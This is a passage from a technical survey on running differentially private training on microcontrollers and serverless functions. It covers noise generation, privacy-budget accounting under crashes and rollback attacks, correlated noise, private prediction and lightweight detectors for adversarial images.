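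Users no longer have to trust the server to add noise, but they now have to trust the processor makers' protections, which have known weaknesses. The new arrangement is much easier for a phone with little memory because the phone doesn't compute gradients. However, raw data must leave the phone, though in encrypted form, and some rules or users may not accept that.

### Training on microcontrollers without privacy

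Microcontrollers can train useful models if they update only part of the network. *On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned an image model with 480,000 parameters to detect whether a photograph contains a person. The model reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with 88.7% when trained in the cloud, and training used 206 KB of the chip's 320 KB of working memory. Lin and colleagues measured memory and speed on the chip but simulated most of their accuracy results on graphics processors.

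Their system does its arithmetic in 8 bits and rescales the gradients to correct for the rounding. It updates only the parameters that improve accuracy most for the memory they use. For one version of the model, these were the biases of the last 22 layers and some or all of the weights in six layers. The system updates each layer as soon as it computes that layer's gradient, then frees the gradient's memory. On another small network, this last step cut peak memory from 335 KB to 141 KB.

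Deutel, Hannig and colleagues (2024) tested three chips in *On-Device Training of Fully Quantized Deep Neural Networks on Cortex-M Microcontrollers*. The smallest had 256 KB of memory and a 64 MHz processor, like the board in Case A. They retrained the last five layers of a network on seven datasets. Only two datasets, both sensor readings over time, fitted on all three chips. Where a task did not fit, they simulated the training on a desktop computer. 8-bit training slightly reduced accuracy on tasks with many classes, but keeping the final layers in 32-bit arithmetic restored it.

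Their software already accumulates gradients one example at a time, as DP-SGD can. They also trained a small network in full, though only the 8-bit version fitted on the two smaller chips.

*TrainDeeploy* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a small transformer with 280,000 parameters on a simulated chip with eight cores and an accelerator for matrix arithmetic. The chip processed up to 11 images a second, with one update per image. Training used 128 KB of fast on-chip memory and 2.5 MB of external memory, so it would not fit on Case A's chip.

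The model had learned from ordinary photographs and then had to classify handwritten digits or satellite images, with only 50 examples of each of ten classes. The last column in the table estimates the ratio of DP noise to the largest possible signal at $\varepsilon = 2$, using the earlier formula, $2\sqrt{TP}/N$, with $N = 500$ records and $T = 100$ steps that each use all the records.

| Trained part | Parameters | Digits | Satellite images | Noise ratio with DP |
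|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | about 1,300 | 88.3% | 76.7% | 1.4 |
| Low-rank adapters in two blocks | about 12,500 | 96.0% | 80.5% | 4.5 |
| Two blocks in full | about 190,000 | 94.6% | 81.5% | 17 |

Without differential privacy, training the two blocks in full works slightly better on satellite images than training adapters, but the noise added for privacy would harm full training about four times as much. With only 500 records, training the adapters or the last layer would probably work better.

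### What clipping and noise would add

None of these three systems uses DP. A brief search found no published measurements of DP-SGD on a microcontroller, so its resource use there has to be estimated.

Lin and colleagues' most effective way to save memory is to update each layer during the backward pass and then discard its gradient. This conflicts with clipping, which requires the size of an example's whole gradient before any layer is updated. One remedy is fast gradient clipping, which needs a second backward pass and a buffer for the clipped sum. The second pass makes each step about 1.7 times as long when the chip trains the whole network. The increase is much smaller when the chip trains only the last layers, because the forward pass then takes most of the time, as Deutel and colleagues found.

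The other remedy is to store the gradient until its length is known. For the 12,500 adapter parameters in TrainDeeploy, a 32-bit gradient and an accumulator take 50 KB each. At 11 records a second, processing 500 records 100 times would take about 76 minutes, not counting any extra time for clipping.

Adding noise takes almost no memory, because the chip can generate one number at a time and add it straight to the accumulator. Even if each number took 1,000 processor cycles, the 650 numbers for Case A's last layer would take about 10 milliseconds at 64 MHz, compared with about 128 milliseconds for 64 forward passes.

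A developer would also have to remove some shortcuts that are harmless without DP. Deutel and colleagues rescale gradients using a running average and spread over earlier examples, and their method for skipping small updates depends on the largest error seen so far. Both let one record affect how the chip handles later ones, and no noise masks that effect. The developer can compute such statistics from noisy gradients instead, or fix them in advance using public data. Lin and colleagues' correction for rounding is safe if the range of a layer's inputs comes from public data, because the correction otherwise depends only on the range of the current weights.

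Microcontrollers look more promising when many of them train together. Suppose 6,500 sensors each train Case A's last layer and a trusted server adds noise with a multiplier of 7. Each update has 650 numbers and takes 2.6 KB. The noise ratio in a round is $7\sqrt{650}/6{,}500$, or about 0.03. Each sensor clips only its finished update, so it can use ordinary training, including immediate weight updates.

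### Hardware that enforces clipping and noise

A user who relies on local noise has to trust third-party training software to clip and add noise. DataGuard, designed by Sanjaya and colleagues, makes the accelerator check that the software does this. The chip attaches a small tag to each 512-byte block of data and treats all data as sensitive by default. One instruction adds noise to a result, records its length and marks it as noised. Another checks the length against the clipping norm and counts the release. Trusted system software lets data leave the device only if the data has passed these checks and the privacy budget allows the release.

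In simulations, DataGuard slowed training by an average of 0.09% to 0.20% across four accelerator designs. The version for per-example clipping slowed it by 0.31% to 0.55%, and by about 2% for one small image model on one design. The extra circuits took up 0.01% to 0.05% of the chip's area. These figures exclude the overhead of private training itself, because the comparison systems already clipped and added noise. The simulated chips were similar to Google's data-centre processors, with 24 MB of on-chip memory for each accelerator, so the results are weak evidence of how DataGuard would perform on microcontrollers. DataGuard cannot track work on the main processor, where most microcontrollers do all their training.

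*DPWatch* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier design that generates the noise on the accelerator. Its average slowdown in simulation was 0.35% on one of Google's older processors and 0.08% on a smaller accelerator with 640 KB of buffers. The extra memory for tags took up 0.015% of the chip's area.

DPWatch's guarantee is much weaker, however, because DPWatch limits each number in the gradient to $C$ separately. A gradient with $P$ numbers can therefore have length up to $C\sqrt P$. In Case A the length can reach $316C$, so noise chosen to protect a single number is far too small to protect the whole gradient.

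It also accepts a number $S$ that exceeds the limit $C$ and increases the noise in proportion to $S$, so the output is $S(1 + zg)$, where $z$ is the noise multiplier and $g$ is a standard Gaussian number. Suppose $z = 1$ and a malicious program submits $1{,}000\,C$ for "yes" and 0 for "no". The output for "no" almost never exceeds $5C$ in size, while the output for "yes" does so more than 99% of the time. The program can therefore send out private data one bit at a time. DataGuard prevents this by blocking data that exceeds the limit.

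### Drawing noise with limited arithmetic

The proofs for DP-SGD assume perfect Gaussian noise, but a chip has only a finite set of numbers. DPWatch uses the Box–Muller method, which turns two random numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$ between 0 and 1 into

$$g = \sqrt{-2 \ln u_1}\,\cos(2\pi u_2).$$

If $u_1$ has 16 bits, its smallest value above zero is $2^{-16}$, so the magnitude of $g$ can never exceed 4.71. True Gaussian noise exceeds that limit about 2.5 times in a million draws, or once in every four vectors of 100,000 numbers. If a dataset could produce an output only with a value of $g$ beyond the limit, anyone who sees that output can rule out that dataset. With 32 bits the limit rises to 6.66, which makes such an output far less likely.

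Gaps between the possible noise values can reveal even more. Suppose a crude noise generator produces only multiples of 0.1, and the true sum is 3.00 without Anna's record and 3.05 with it. The output is then a multiple of 0.1 if her record is absent and falls halfway between two multiples if it is present, so a single output reveals which is true, however large the noise. Ordinary floating-point numbers have much smaller gaps, but the pattern of possible outputs can still depend on the data. Sanjaya and colleagues warn that a changed rounding mode during clipping can break the guarantee without noticeably affecting accuracy, so normal testing would miss it.

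The safest remedy is to round the clipped gradient to a fixed grid and add noise drawn from a distribution over whole grid steps. Every dataset then has the same possible outputs. This also suits chips without floating-point hardware. But rounding can make a gradient longer, and the noise has to allow for that. With $s$ grid steps per unit and $d$ coordinates, Xu and colleagues' bound on the new length is

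$$C_{\text{new}}^2 = C^2 + \frac{d}{4s^2} + \frac{C}{s} + \frac{\sqrt d}{2s^2}.$$

For Case A with $C = 1$, a grid of 1,000 steps per unit increases the length by 1.3%. A grid of 100 steps increases it by 88%, so the noise has to be almost twice as large. Very low precision therefore reduces accuracy, and it is also harder to implement correctly.

Running time can also leak information. Some noise generators discard unsuitable draws and draw again, so their running time may depend on the noise they produce. An attacker who learns the noise can subtract it. Xu and colleagues' rounding step repeats until the result is short enough, which takes at most about 2.5 attempts on average, but the number of attempts can depend on the private update. Network delays would probably hide these timing differences from a distant server, but someone holding a microcontroller could measure them much more precisely,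 along with the chip's power use.

A careful implementation performs the same number of operations regardless of the data and noise, or waits until a fixed time before sending anything. It also needs unpredictable random numbers. DataGuard's prototype draws its noise with NumPy, a general-purpose numerical library whose usual generators are not designed to resist an attacker, although the prototype's design allows them to be replaced. On a microcontroller, a hardware source of randomness should seed a cryptographic generator. If the chip starts from the same seed after every reset, the noise repeats, and an attacker can subtract two outputs with identical noise to recover the exact difference between the private updates.

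## What private training must remember between runs

Each training run on the same records uses up more of the privacy budget. The trainer therefore needs a record of how much earlier runs have used, which must survive crashes, restarts and cold starts. The record can be a single number, which fits on any platform, but making sure that nobody loses, copies or resets it is harder.

### How losses add up

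The basic composition rule adds the parameters. If release $i$ satisfies $(\varepsilon_i, \delta_i)$-DP, all the releases together satisfy $(\sum_i \varepsilon_i, \sum_i \delta_i)$-DP. Advanced composition is a tighter rule for many small releases. If $k$ releases each satisfy $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP, then for any extra failure probability $\hat\delta > 0$ the totals are

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)k + \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\hat\delta)}, \qquad \delta_{\text{total}} = k\delta + \hat\delta.$$

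With $\hat\delta = 10^{-5}$, a hundred releases at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ have a total $\varepsilon$ of about 5.9 under the advanced rule and 10 under the basic one. But for three releases at $\varepsilon = 2$, the advanced rule gives 55 and the basic rule gives 6. Both bounds are valid, so the accountant can use the smaller.

An even tighter rule applies to Gaussian noise. A release satisfies $\mu$-Gaussian DP if detecting one record is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean $\mu$, both with standard deviation 1. One full-batch step with noise multiplier $\sigma$ has $\mu = 1/\sigma$, and several releases together have $\mu = \sqrt{\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + \dots}$. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, an $\varepsilon$ of 2 corresponds to a $\mu$ of about 0.5. Three such releases together have a $\mu$ of 0.87, or an $\varepsilon$ of about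 3.7.

### Stopping at a cap or reporting the total

Standard composition theorems assume that the number of runs and their privacy parameters are fixed in advance. A developer who keeps training until the model is good enough breaks that assumption, because the stopping point depends on the results. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) introduced two tools for this case. A privacy filter takes a total budget and halts the process before a run would exceed it. A privacy odometer has no cap and reports a bound on the privacy loss after each run, and these bounds must all hold simultaneously.

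Adding up the parameters of the completed runs gives a valid filter and odometer. Putting those parameters into the advanced composition formula does not, although *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) describes filters that essentially match that formula. An odometer sometimes has to report a slightly higher loss than a filter would allow for. Only the filter guarantees DP with a bound set in advance, as *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) points out. A small device that trains unattended should use a filter.

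The Gaussian rule also gives a valid filter, which lets training continue as long as the sum of the $\mu_i^2$ stays within $\mu_B^2$, where $\mu_B$ is the budget. With a total $\varepsilon$ of 8 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this filter allows eleven full-batch runs at $\varepsilon = 2$. Basic composition allows four, and their total $\delta$ is $4 \times 10^{-5}$.

The most precise accounting programs track a curve of possible attacks instead of one number. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) proves that stopping when this curve reaches a limit can break the guarantee if later settings depend on earlier outputs. The paper's counterexample uses Gaussian noise and randomly sampled batches, as DP-SGD does. Developers can still use these programs if their plan is fixed, but if they change the noise or batch size along the way, they need another filter, such as one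 based on Rényi DP, a variant in which privacy losses add up.

A privacy filter can allow more runs if it uses a record of which private algorithms actually ran, rather than only the original plan. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) constructs cases where such a filter can allow arbitrarily more releases. These cases are extreme, but they support recording the actual noise and number of steps of each run. Using the outputs to decide when to stop is riskier, and some natural rules of this kind break the privacy guarantee.

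### One job, run three times

Suppose a serverless job trains a model with full batches at $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. It saves the model where an attacker can read it, then crashes before reporting success. The platform retries the job, which saves a second model and crashes again. The third attempt succeeds, so the accountant records one run at $\varepsilon = 2$, but the attacker has three models trained with independent noise.

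Basic composition gives a total $\varepsilon$ of 6 and a $\delta$ of $3 \times 10^{-5}$. If each whole run satisfies Gaussian DP with $\mu = 0.5$, a tighter analysis gives a total $\varepsilon$ of 3.7. Ignoring $\delta$, an attacker who starts 50% sure that Anna's record was in the data can be at most 88% sure after seeing one model. After three models, the limit is 97.6% under the tighter analysis and 99.8% under basic composition.

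The extra loss is easiest to see when a job publishes a single noisy average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, an attacker who averages the answers from three runs reduces it to $2/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.15. Averaging out the noise in three neural networks is harder, but the privacy guarantee must hold against the best possible attack.

If each retry reproduces the first model exactly, the attacker gets three copies of one file and $\varepsilon$ stays at 2. Exact reproduction requires the same records, batches, random seed and arithmetic. The trainer must not reuse the seed after the data has changed, because the repeated noise could then cancel out. Even with the same data, a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order and produce a slightly different model. A safer method is to save the finished model privately before releasing it, and resend that copy after a crash.

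### Rollbacks, parallel workers and wrong samples

Restoring a backup may also restore an old record of the privacy budget. Jin, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Do Not Forget*, showed how an attacker can do this deliberately, even when the private computation runs in trusted hardware, a protected area of a processor. The protected area loses its memory when it restarts, so it has to save the budget on an ordinary disk. The attackers waited until the budget ran out, killed the program, restarted it and supplied the original budget file. Encryption and signatures did not help, because the old file was genuine.

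In their test on 1,000 census records, a single answer about income at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ had a relative squared error of about 0.25. Averaging ten independent answers should reduce that to about 0.025. Of the nine DP systems that Jin and colleagues surveyed, only PySyft saved its privacy budget to permanent storage, and it had no protection against this attack.

Parallel workers can overspend the privacy budget even without an attacker. Suppose two workers start together and both read a remaining budget of 4. Each spends 3 and writes back 1, so the record shows 3 spent when the true total is 6. Attackers can cause the same problem by starting several copies of a program from one saved state.

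Restarts can also change how many times a record is used. Suppose a job is meant to go through its shuffled data once but crashes after 60%. If the checkpoint holds the model but not the position in the data, the job may start again from the first record and use 60% of the records twice. With a noise multiplier of 2, the $\varepsilon$ for those records rises from 2 to almost 3. A checkpoint should therefore include the data position, the sampler's random state and the number of steps counted so far in the privacy accounting.

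### Keeping the record safe

The simplest precaution is to deduct a run's privacy loss from the privacy budget before the run starts. If the run crashes, some budget may be wasted, but none is used without being recorded. If one run in five fails and every retry draws fresh noise, each finished model uses 25% more budget on average.

Parallel workers also need an atomic counter, which checks and changes its value in one indivisible operation. A function sends an outside database a request to reduce the budget from 4 to 1, and the database does so only if the value is still 4. If a second function had also read 4, its request fails, so it reads the budget again, gets 1 and stops. This adds a network round trip to each run, which is negligible for training. The counter protects against crashes and races, but not against someone who can restore the database itself.

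Jin and colleagues' system, ElephantDP, protects against that attacker too. It keeps a counter and a fingerprint of the latest state on a separate group of trusted machines, which accept an update only if its number is one higher than the last update's. ElephantDP computes an answer, saves it with the reduced budget, updates the counter and only then releases the answer. After a crash, it sends the saved answer again.

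Updating the counter took 1.4 milliseconds with three machines and 3.1 with seven. ElephantDP took 1.1 to 3.2 times as long as an unprotected system across six kinds of query. Computing a simple average took 6.2 milliseconds instead of 3.1, and computing a correlation took 29.1 instead of 27.6. The saved state was well under 1 KB for most queries, but for model training it would have to include the model, which is 102.4 MB in Case B.

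ElephantDP is vulnerable if the attacker can measure running time. The attacker can request a computation, time it, kill the program before it saves anything, and repeat this as often as needed. In *MammothDP*, Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026) timed the private training of decision trees at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. At that setting, an attacker with a false alarm rate of 0.2% should detect a record at most about 0.22% of the time, but they detected it 29% of the time. They chose an easy case, with three records and 30,000 trees, but the guarantee is supposed to hold there too.

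Their own system, MammothDP, limits how often the computation can run. It stores a chain of hashes (short fingerprints) in a security chip. For the $n$th batch of training data $d_n$, the new value is $h_n = \text{hash}(h_{n-1}, d_n)$. A training call has four steps:

1. **Check.** Load the saved model, budget and $h_{n-1}$ from disk, and stop if $h_{n-1}$ differs from the chip's value.
2. **Commit.** Save the new data and write $h_n$ to the chip.
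3. **Train.** Run the private training and deduct its cost.
4. **Save.** Write the new model, budget and $h_n$ to disk.

If the program crashes during training, the chip holds $h_n$ but the disk still holds $h_{n-1}$. A recovery routine hashes the saved data with $h_{n-1}$ and continues only if the result matches the chip's $h_n$. It can therefore repeat only the interrupted computation, and it uses the same seed.

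However, the printed pseudocode passes the same stored seed to every training call. If the trainer used that seed directly, calls on different data would draw the same noise. Deriving each call's seed from the stored seed and $h_n$ would avoid this and still reproduce the noise during recovery.

Rollback protection took 0.5 seconds to set up and 5 seconds for each training call or recovery. Together with the trusted hardware, it made training 2.8 to 8.3 times slower than the original tree-training program. Making the running time independent of the data increased it to between 1.6 and 69.4 times the original. The system also hides the number of records by adding about 10,000 dummy records on average. That is small compared with the 120,300 records in its largest dataset, but it would make the smallest, with 1,300, almost nine times as large.

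MammothDP can also stop adding trees early, based on gradients that already contain noise, so the decision uses no extra privacy budget. The developer can reuse the budget set aside for the unbuilt trees only if a privacy filter tracks the privacy loss on the dataset.

Five seconds is acceptable for a long training run, even in Case B's 60-second function. But a serverless function generally cannot use its host's security chip, so the operator would need an external service. A microcontroller can keep a counter in flash, where one write per training run causes little wear, but someone with physical access to the chip may be able to restore the old contents. Some chips have bits that software can set once and never clear. A device with eight such bits could enforce a limit of eight runs by setting one before each run.

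Another option is to make old data unavailable. Google's Mayfly system for phone statistics, which Bian, Cheu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mayfly*, accepts only queries about future periods and cannot query past data again. It guarantees $\varepsilon = 2$ per device per week, so it doesn't have to keep one budget record for years. A device that takes part for a year can still reach a total $\varepsilon$ of 104 under basic composition.

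### Proving that a run followed the rules

Even a correctly kept budget record understates the privacy loss if the trainer secretly adds less noise than the record assumes. Ge and colleagues guard against this by using trusted hardware to spot-check the graphics processors' work. Training entirely inside the trusted hardware would make spot checks unnecessary, but took 8 to 9.2 times as long for language models and about 20 times as long for CIFAR-10.

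Spot checks catch frequent cheating much more reliably than rare cheating. If the hardware rechecked 5% of steps, it would have a 92% chance of catching a trainer who falsified 50 steps, but only a 23% chance of catching one who falsified five. In Ge and colleagues' tests, falsifying fewer than 50 steps gave the trainer little or no gain in accuracy and caused no measurable extra leakage. They tested only three attacks, all designed to improve accuracy, so an attack designed to leak data might do more damage.

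The verifier also has to accept small rounding differences between the two processors, and a dishonest trainer can hide small changes within that tolerance. The system limits how much these changes can accumulate. Proof that one run was correct does not show how many other runs used the same records, so a verifier still needs a protected budget counter.

### Noise that depends on earlier noise

Ordinary DP-SGD draws new noise at every step and can discard it afterwards. Correlated-noise training, which Google uses for Gboard, stores some of the earlier noise and subtracts part of it later, so less noise builds up in the model.

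A two-step example shows why subtracting part of the earlier noise helps. Suppose each record takes part in only one step. With independent noise of variance 1 at each step, the sum of the two updates has noise of variance 2. If the first step instead adds $z_1$ and the second adds $z_2 - 0.5z_1$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent draws, the total noise is $0.5z_1 + z_2$. Its variance is 1.25 if each draw has variance 1. However, the subtraction weakens the protection of the first step, so each draw needs 25% more variance to keep the same guarantee. This raises the total variance to $1.25 \times 1.25$, or about 1.56, which is 22% less than with independent noise. The first update is noisier than it would be with independent noise, but the model after both steps is more accurate.

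Methods differ in how much noise they have to store. Tree aggregation groups the steps into a binary tree with separate noise for each group, and it keeps about $\log_2 n$ noise vectors for $n$ steps. A banded matrix mixes each step's noise with that of a fixed number of earlier steps and keeps one vector for each. Buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) matrices replace this long history with a few running sums. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, compute the noise $n_t$ for step $t$ from a fresh draw $z_t$ and buffers $s_j$:

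$$n_t = z_t - \sum_j \omega_j s_{j,t-1}, \qquad s_{j,t} = \theta_j s_{j,t-1} + n_t.$$

Each step multiplies every buffer by its own factor $\theta_j$, between 0 and 1, and $\omega_j$ sets how much of the buffer to subtract. About four buffers are enough. The table shows the extra memory for 1,000 steps at 4 bytes per number, with a band of 400.

| Noise | Stored vectors | Case A, last layer | Case A, full model | Case B |
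|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BLT | about 4 | 10 KB | 1.6 MB | 0.4 GB |
| Tree aggregation | 10 | 26 KB | 4 MB | 1 GB |
| Banded matrix | 400 | 1 MB | 160 MB | 41 GB |

Banded matrices add the least noise of these correlated methods. For one production language model, switching from tree aggregation to a banded matrix reduced $\rho$ from 0.52 to 0.24 with all other settings unchanged. $\varepsilon$ fell from 7.4 to 4.9 under the simple conversion used for Gboard. But the band often has to cover hundreds or thousands of steps, and the trainer must estimate in advance the number of steps and the gap between a device's turns. Performance drops quickly if training runs longer than planned or devices return too soon. BLTs add almost as little noise and tolerate wrong estimates much better, so they are the best choice when memory is tight.

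In Case A, BLT buffers for the last layer fit easily beside the 13 KB needed for training. In Case B, they bring the total to about 1 GB, which also fits. But if each function call performs only one step, loading the buffers from outside storage takes about 5 seconds at AWS's default speed, and saving them takes about as long.

The buffers must also stay secret, because someone who has them and the published updates may be able to remove some of the noise. If a crash erases them, training can continue with empty buffers. This reduces accuracy but doesn't increase privacy loss, because the next step has no earlier noise to subtract. Repeating steps from an old checkpoint with fresh noise does increase privacy loss, as any other retry does.

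In federated training, each phone also has to store a record of when it last took part. If reinstalling the app erases that record, the phone may take part again sooner than the privacy analysis assumes.

### Paying for every answer

Private prediction adds noise to a model's answers instead of its training. One method divides the records among many models, trains each without noise and has them vote on every input. Adding or removing a record affects only one model, so it can change at most two vote counts by one each. Adding Laplace noise with scale $2/\varepsilon$ to each count and returning the label with the highest noisy count gives $\varepsilon$-DP for that answer.

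The privacy budget runs out quickly. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per answer, a total budget of $\varepsilon = 8$ allows 80 answers under basic composition and 168 under advanced composition with $\hat\delta = 10^{-5}$. A service with 10,000 requests a day would use up 168 answers in about 24 minutes, and a sensor that classifies one reading a second would use them up in under three minutes. The service can repeat a stored answer to an identical question without using more of the budget, but it then has to store every answer.

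Each new answer also needs a safe budget update. ElephantDP's delay of a few milliseconds would be acceptable, but MammothDP's 5 seconds per call would be too long. Memory is another obstacle on small devices. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 28 votes, so the method needs hundreds of models. The parameters of 250 models of Case A's size, at 8 bits each, take up 25 MB, while the Arduino board has 1 MB of flash.

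Private prediction is more useful for producing a small number of labels on a server. The developer uses the voting models to label 168 public examples, then trains one small model on those labeled examples. That model can run on a microcontroller and make any number of predictions with no further privacy loss.

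## Filtering each input on its own

Stateless filters keep no record of earlier inputs, so a crash or a cold start cannot weaken them. The fastest take a few hundredths of a millisecond per input, while the slowest run the model a hundred times or more.

Researchers mostly test these filters against a few standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes an input $x$ with correct label $y$ and moves every pixel by the same small amount $a$, in whichever direction increases the model's loss $\ell$:

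$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + a\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x, y)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps every pixel within $a$ of its original value. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error. AutoAttack runs several strong attacks and chooses their settings automatically.

### Changing the input

Bit-depth reduction, one of the simplest filters, rounds each pixel to fewer levels. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, 17 apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If an attack changes a pixel from 100 to 104, rounding removes the change because both values become 102. But 110 becomes 102 and 112 becomes 119, so rounding can also turn a change of 2 into one of 17.

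Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and a median filter uses the middle value instead. JPEG compression splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the fine ones most heavily. Shrinking an image and enlarging it again also removes fine detail. None of these filters needs an extra pass through the model.

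Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, tested six transformations as filters on 500 images, using ResNet50 (the model in Case B) and two compact networks designed for phones, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. All three models classified every image correctly before the attack. The attacker used FGSM and did not know about the filter. The table shows how often each filter restored the right answer when the faintest attack had succeeded.

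| Filter | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 | Harmless images still correct, EfficientNetB0 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | 52.2% | 16.3% | 0.2% | 57.0% | 0.02 ms |
| Mild blur, then JPEG | 31.2% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 78.8% | – |
| Strong blur | 29.1% | 17.6% | 0.4% | 63.2% | 0.15 ms |
| Median, 5 by 5 pixels | 22.1% | 13.2% | 0.0% | 55.2% | – |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 22.1% | 18.3% | 0.6% | 80.4% | 0.74 ms |
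| Halving the size and enlarging | 15.7% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 73.4% | – |

The three filters with reported times were far faster than the models, which took 390 to 844 ms per image on a cloud processor. But the best recovery was only 52% on ResNet50 and 26% on MobileNetV2, and recovery on MobileNetV2 stayed below 9% against stronger attacks. Rounding to 4 bits also made EfficientNetB0 misclassify 43% of the harmless images it had previously got right. Training the model on filtered images would probably reduce this loss, but Mukta and colleagues used the models unchanged. They found no significant link between how well a filter preserved the picture and how often it restored the right answer.

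The attack in the table was unusually faint. It changed each pixel by 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, about an eighth of one step in an 8-bit image, so correct rounding to 8 bits would normally erase it.

The near-zero results for EfficientNetB0 may come from a fault in the experiment. Its attacked images had a similarity score of 4.56 decibels against the originals at every attack strength, while the other models' images scored about 51 decibels under the weakest attack. Comparing a photograph with an almost black picture gives a score of roughly 4.56. If a scaling error had erased the images, no filter could have recovered them. Mukta and colleagues attribute the constant score to the model's internal scaling. They exclude the score from their comparison of image quality but keep the model's 0.6% result as a main finding. Without EfficientNetB0, the evidence that compact networks are harder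 to protect comes from one compact model.

### Comparing answers before and after

Feature squeezing, a method by Xu, Evans and Qi, uses the same transformations to detect attacks. The device runs the model on the original input $x$ and on a transformed copy $t(x)$, then adds up the differences between the two sets of class probabilities:

$$\Delta = \sum_c \big|p_c(x) - p_c(t(x))\big|.$$

If the model gives 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog" before the transformation, and 30% and 70% after it, $\Delta$ is 1.2. The filter flags the input when $\Delta$ exceeds a threshold. The idea is that the transformation should change the model's output more for a carefully tuned attack than for an ordinary image. Each transformed copy needs one extra pass through the model.

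Mukta and colleagues propose this method for compact networks, where the transformations failed to restore the right answer. They describe the overhead as negligible, but this is true only of the transformation. The second inference takes about 400 ms on either compact model.

Their argument also contradicts their rule. They say that transformations greatly change the model's answers on harmless images but barely change them on attacked ones. If so, a rule that flags large changes would mostly flag harmless images, and the filter should flag small changes instead.

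But their results do not show that the filter barely changes attacked answers, because they counted only how often the right label came back. If the true label is "cat" and the filter changes the attacked answer from "dog" to "truck", that counts as a failed recovery even though the output changed. To test the proposal, they would have to measure $\Delta$ on both kinds of image, which they leave to future work.

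### Scores from the model's own layers

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) look for inconsistencies inside the model. They found that an adversarial change often grows sharply between a few consecutive layers, while ordinary changes such as cropping or mild noise grow more evenly. Their detector combines two scores and needs only harmless examples for training.

For the first score, small networks learn to reconstruct the outputs of $K$ earlier layers from the last hidden layer. Let $e_k$ be the squared reconstruction error for layer $k$. The detector converts these errors into shares $q_k$ that add up to 1, using the softmax function, and computes

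$$\Big(\log K + \sum_k q_k \log q_k\Big)\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e_k\Big).$$

The first factor is zero if all the errors are equal and reaches $\log K$ if one layer accounts for all the error. The second factor grows with the average error.

The second score uses a slightly altered copy of the input. It is high when the alteration changes the model's answer a lot compared with its effect on the hidden layers, and when the model's confidence was already low before the alteration. The detector learns the alterations from harmless images, on which they should barely change the answer. It rescales both scores so that each follows a standard normal distribution on harmless inputs, then squares them and adds the squares. The sum averages 2 for harmless inputs and, if the two scores were independent, would exceed 6 for 5% of them.

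This detector needs one extra pass for each altered copy, and one copy worked about as well as four. The full detector for ResNet-110 had 2.6 million parameters, more than the 1.7 million in ResNet-110 itself. A version with about 0.4 million parameters worked almost as well against PGD. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless images, overall accuracy on harmless images fell from 92.5% to 88.7%.

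The detector also needs memory to keep the layer outputs until the chip has computed the last hidden layer. Software for small chips normally overwrites each layer's output as soon as the next layer has used it. The detector suits deep networks better than very small ones. In a network with two hidden layers, it can reconstruct only one, so $K = 1$ and the first score is always zero.

### A small separate detector

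A separate detector avoids the second pass through the main model. *RobustEdge* (Moitra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) describes one with three convolutional layers that takes up about 12 KB. It runs on the device and blocks suspicious images before the device sends them to a classifier in the cloud.

The detector computes the average magnitude of each layer's outputs. Training pushes this average towards 0.1 for harmless images and, for attacked ones, towards 0.9 in the first layer, 1.3 in the second and 2 in the third. If the first layer's average is clearly low or clearly high, the detector stops there. Otherwise it continues to the next layer. With the chosen thresholds, about 62% of harmless images pass after the first layer and 3% trigger an alarm there.

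On a Raspberry Pi 4, the detector took 0.3 ms when it stopped after one layer and 1.3 ms when it used all three. Sending an image over Wi-Fi took 3.5 ms. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the system's accuracy on harmless images fell from 62% to 59%. The detector therefore rejected about one in twenty of the harmless images that the classifier would have got right.

Detection was good against FGSM and PGD, with an AUC above 0.96, but weaker against Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack, with an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8. AUC is the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For comparison, Moitra and colleagues list an AUC of 0.505 for feature squeezing against a weak PGD attack.

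They also counted random Gaussian noise as an attack, and the detector caught it as reliably as it caught FGSM. The detector may therefore be responding to noise in general, which would be a drawback for a camera in poor light.

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does most of its processing without a neural network. It computes 51 numbers from each image, such as the share of fine detail, the directions of edges and the distance from a set of normal images. A classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters then makes the decision. It was 97.8% to 99.75% accurate on the types of attack used in its training and 86.2% to 99.6% on others. The Fourier transform step needs about 8 KB of memory per colour channel for a 32 by 32 image at 32-bit precision, and about 400 KB for a 224 by 224 image.

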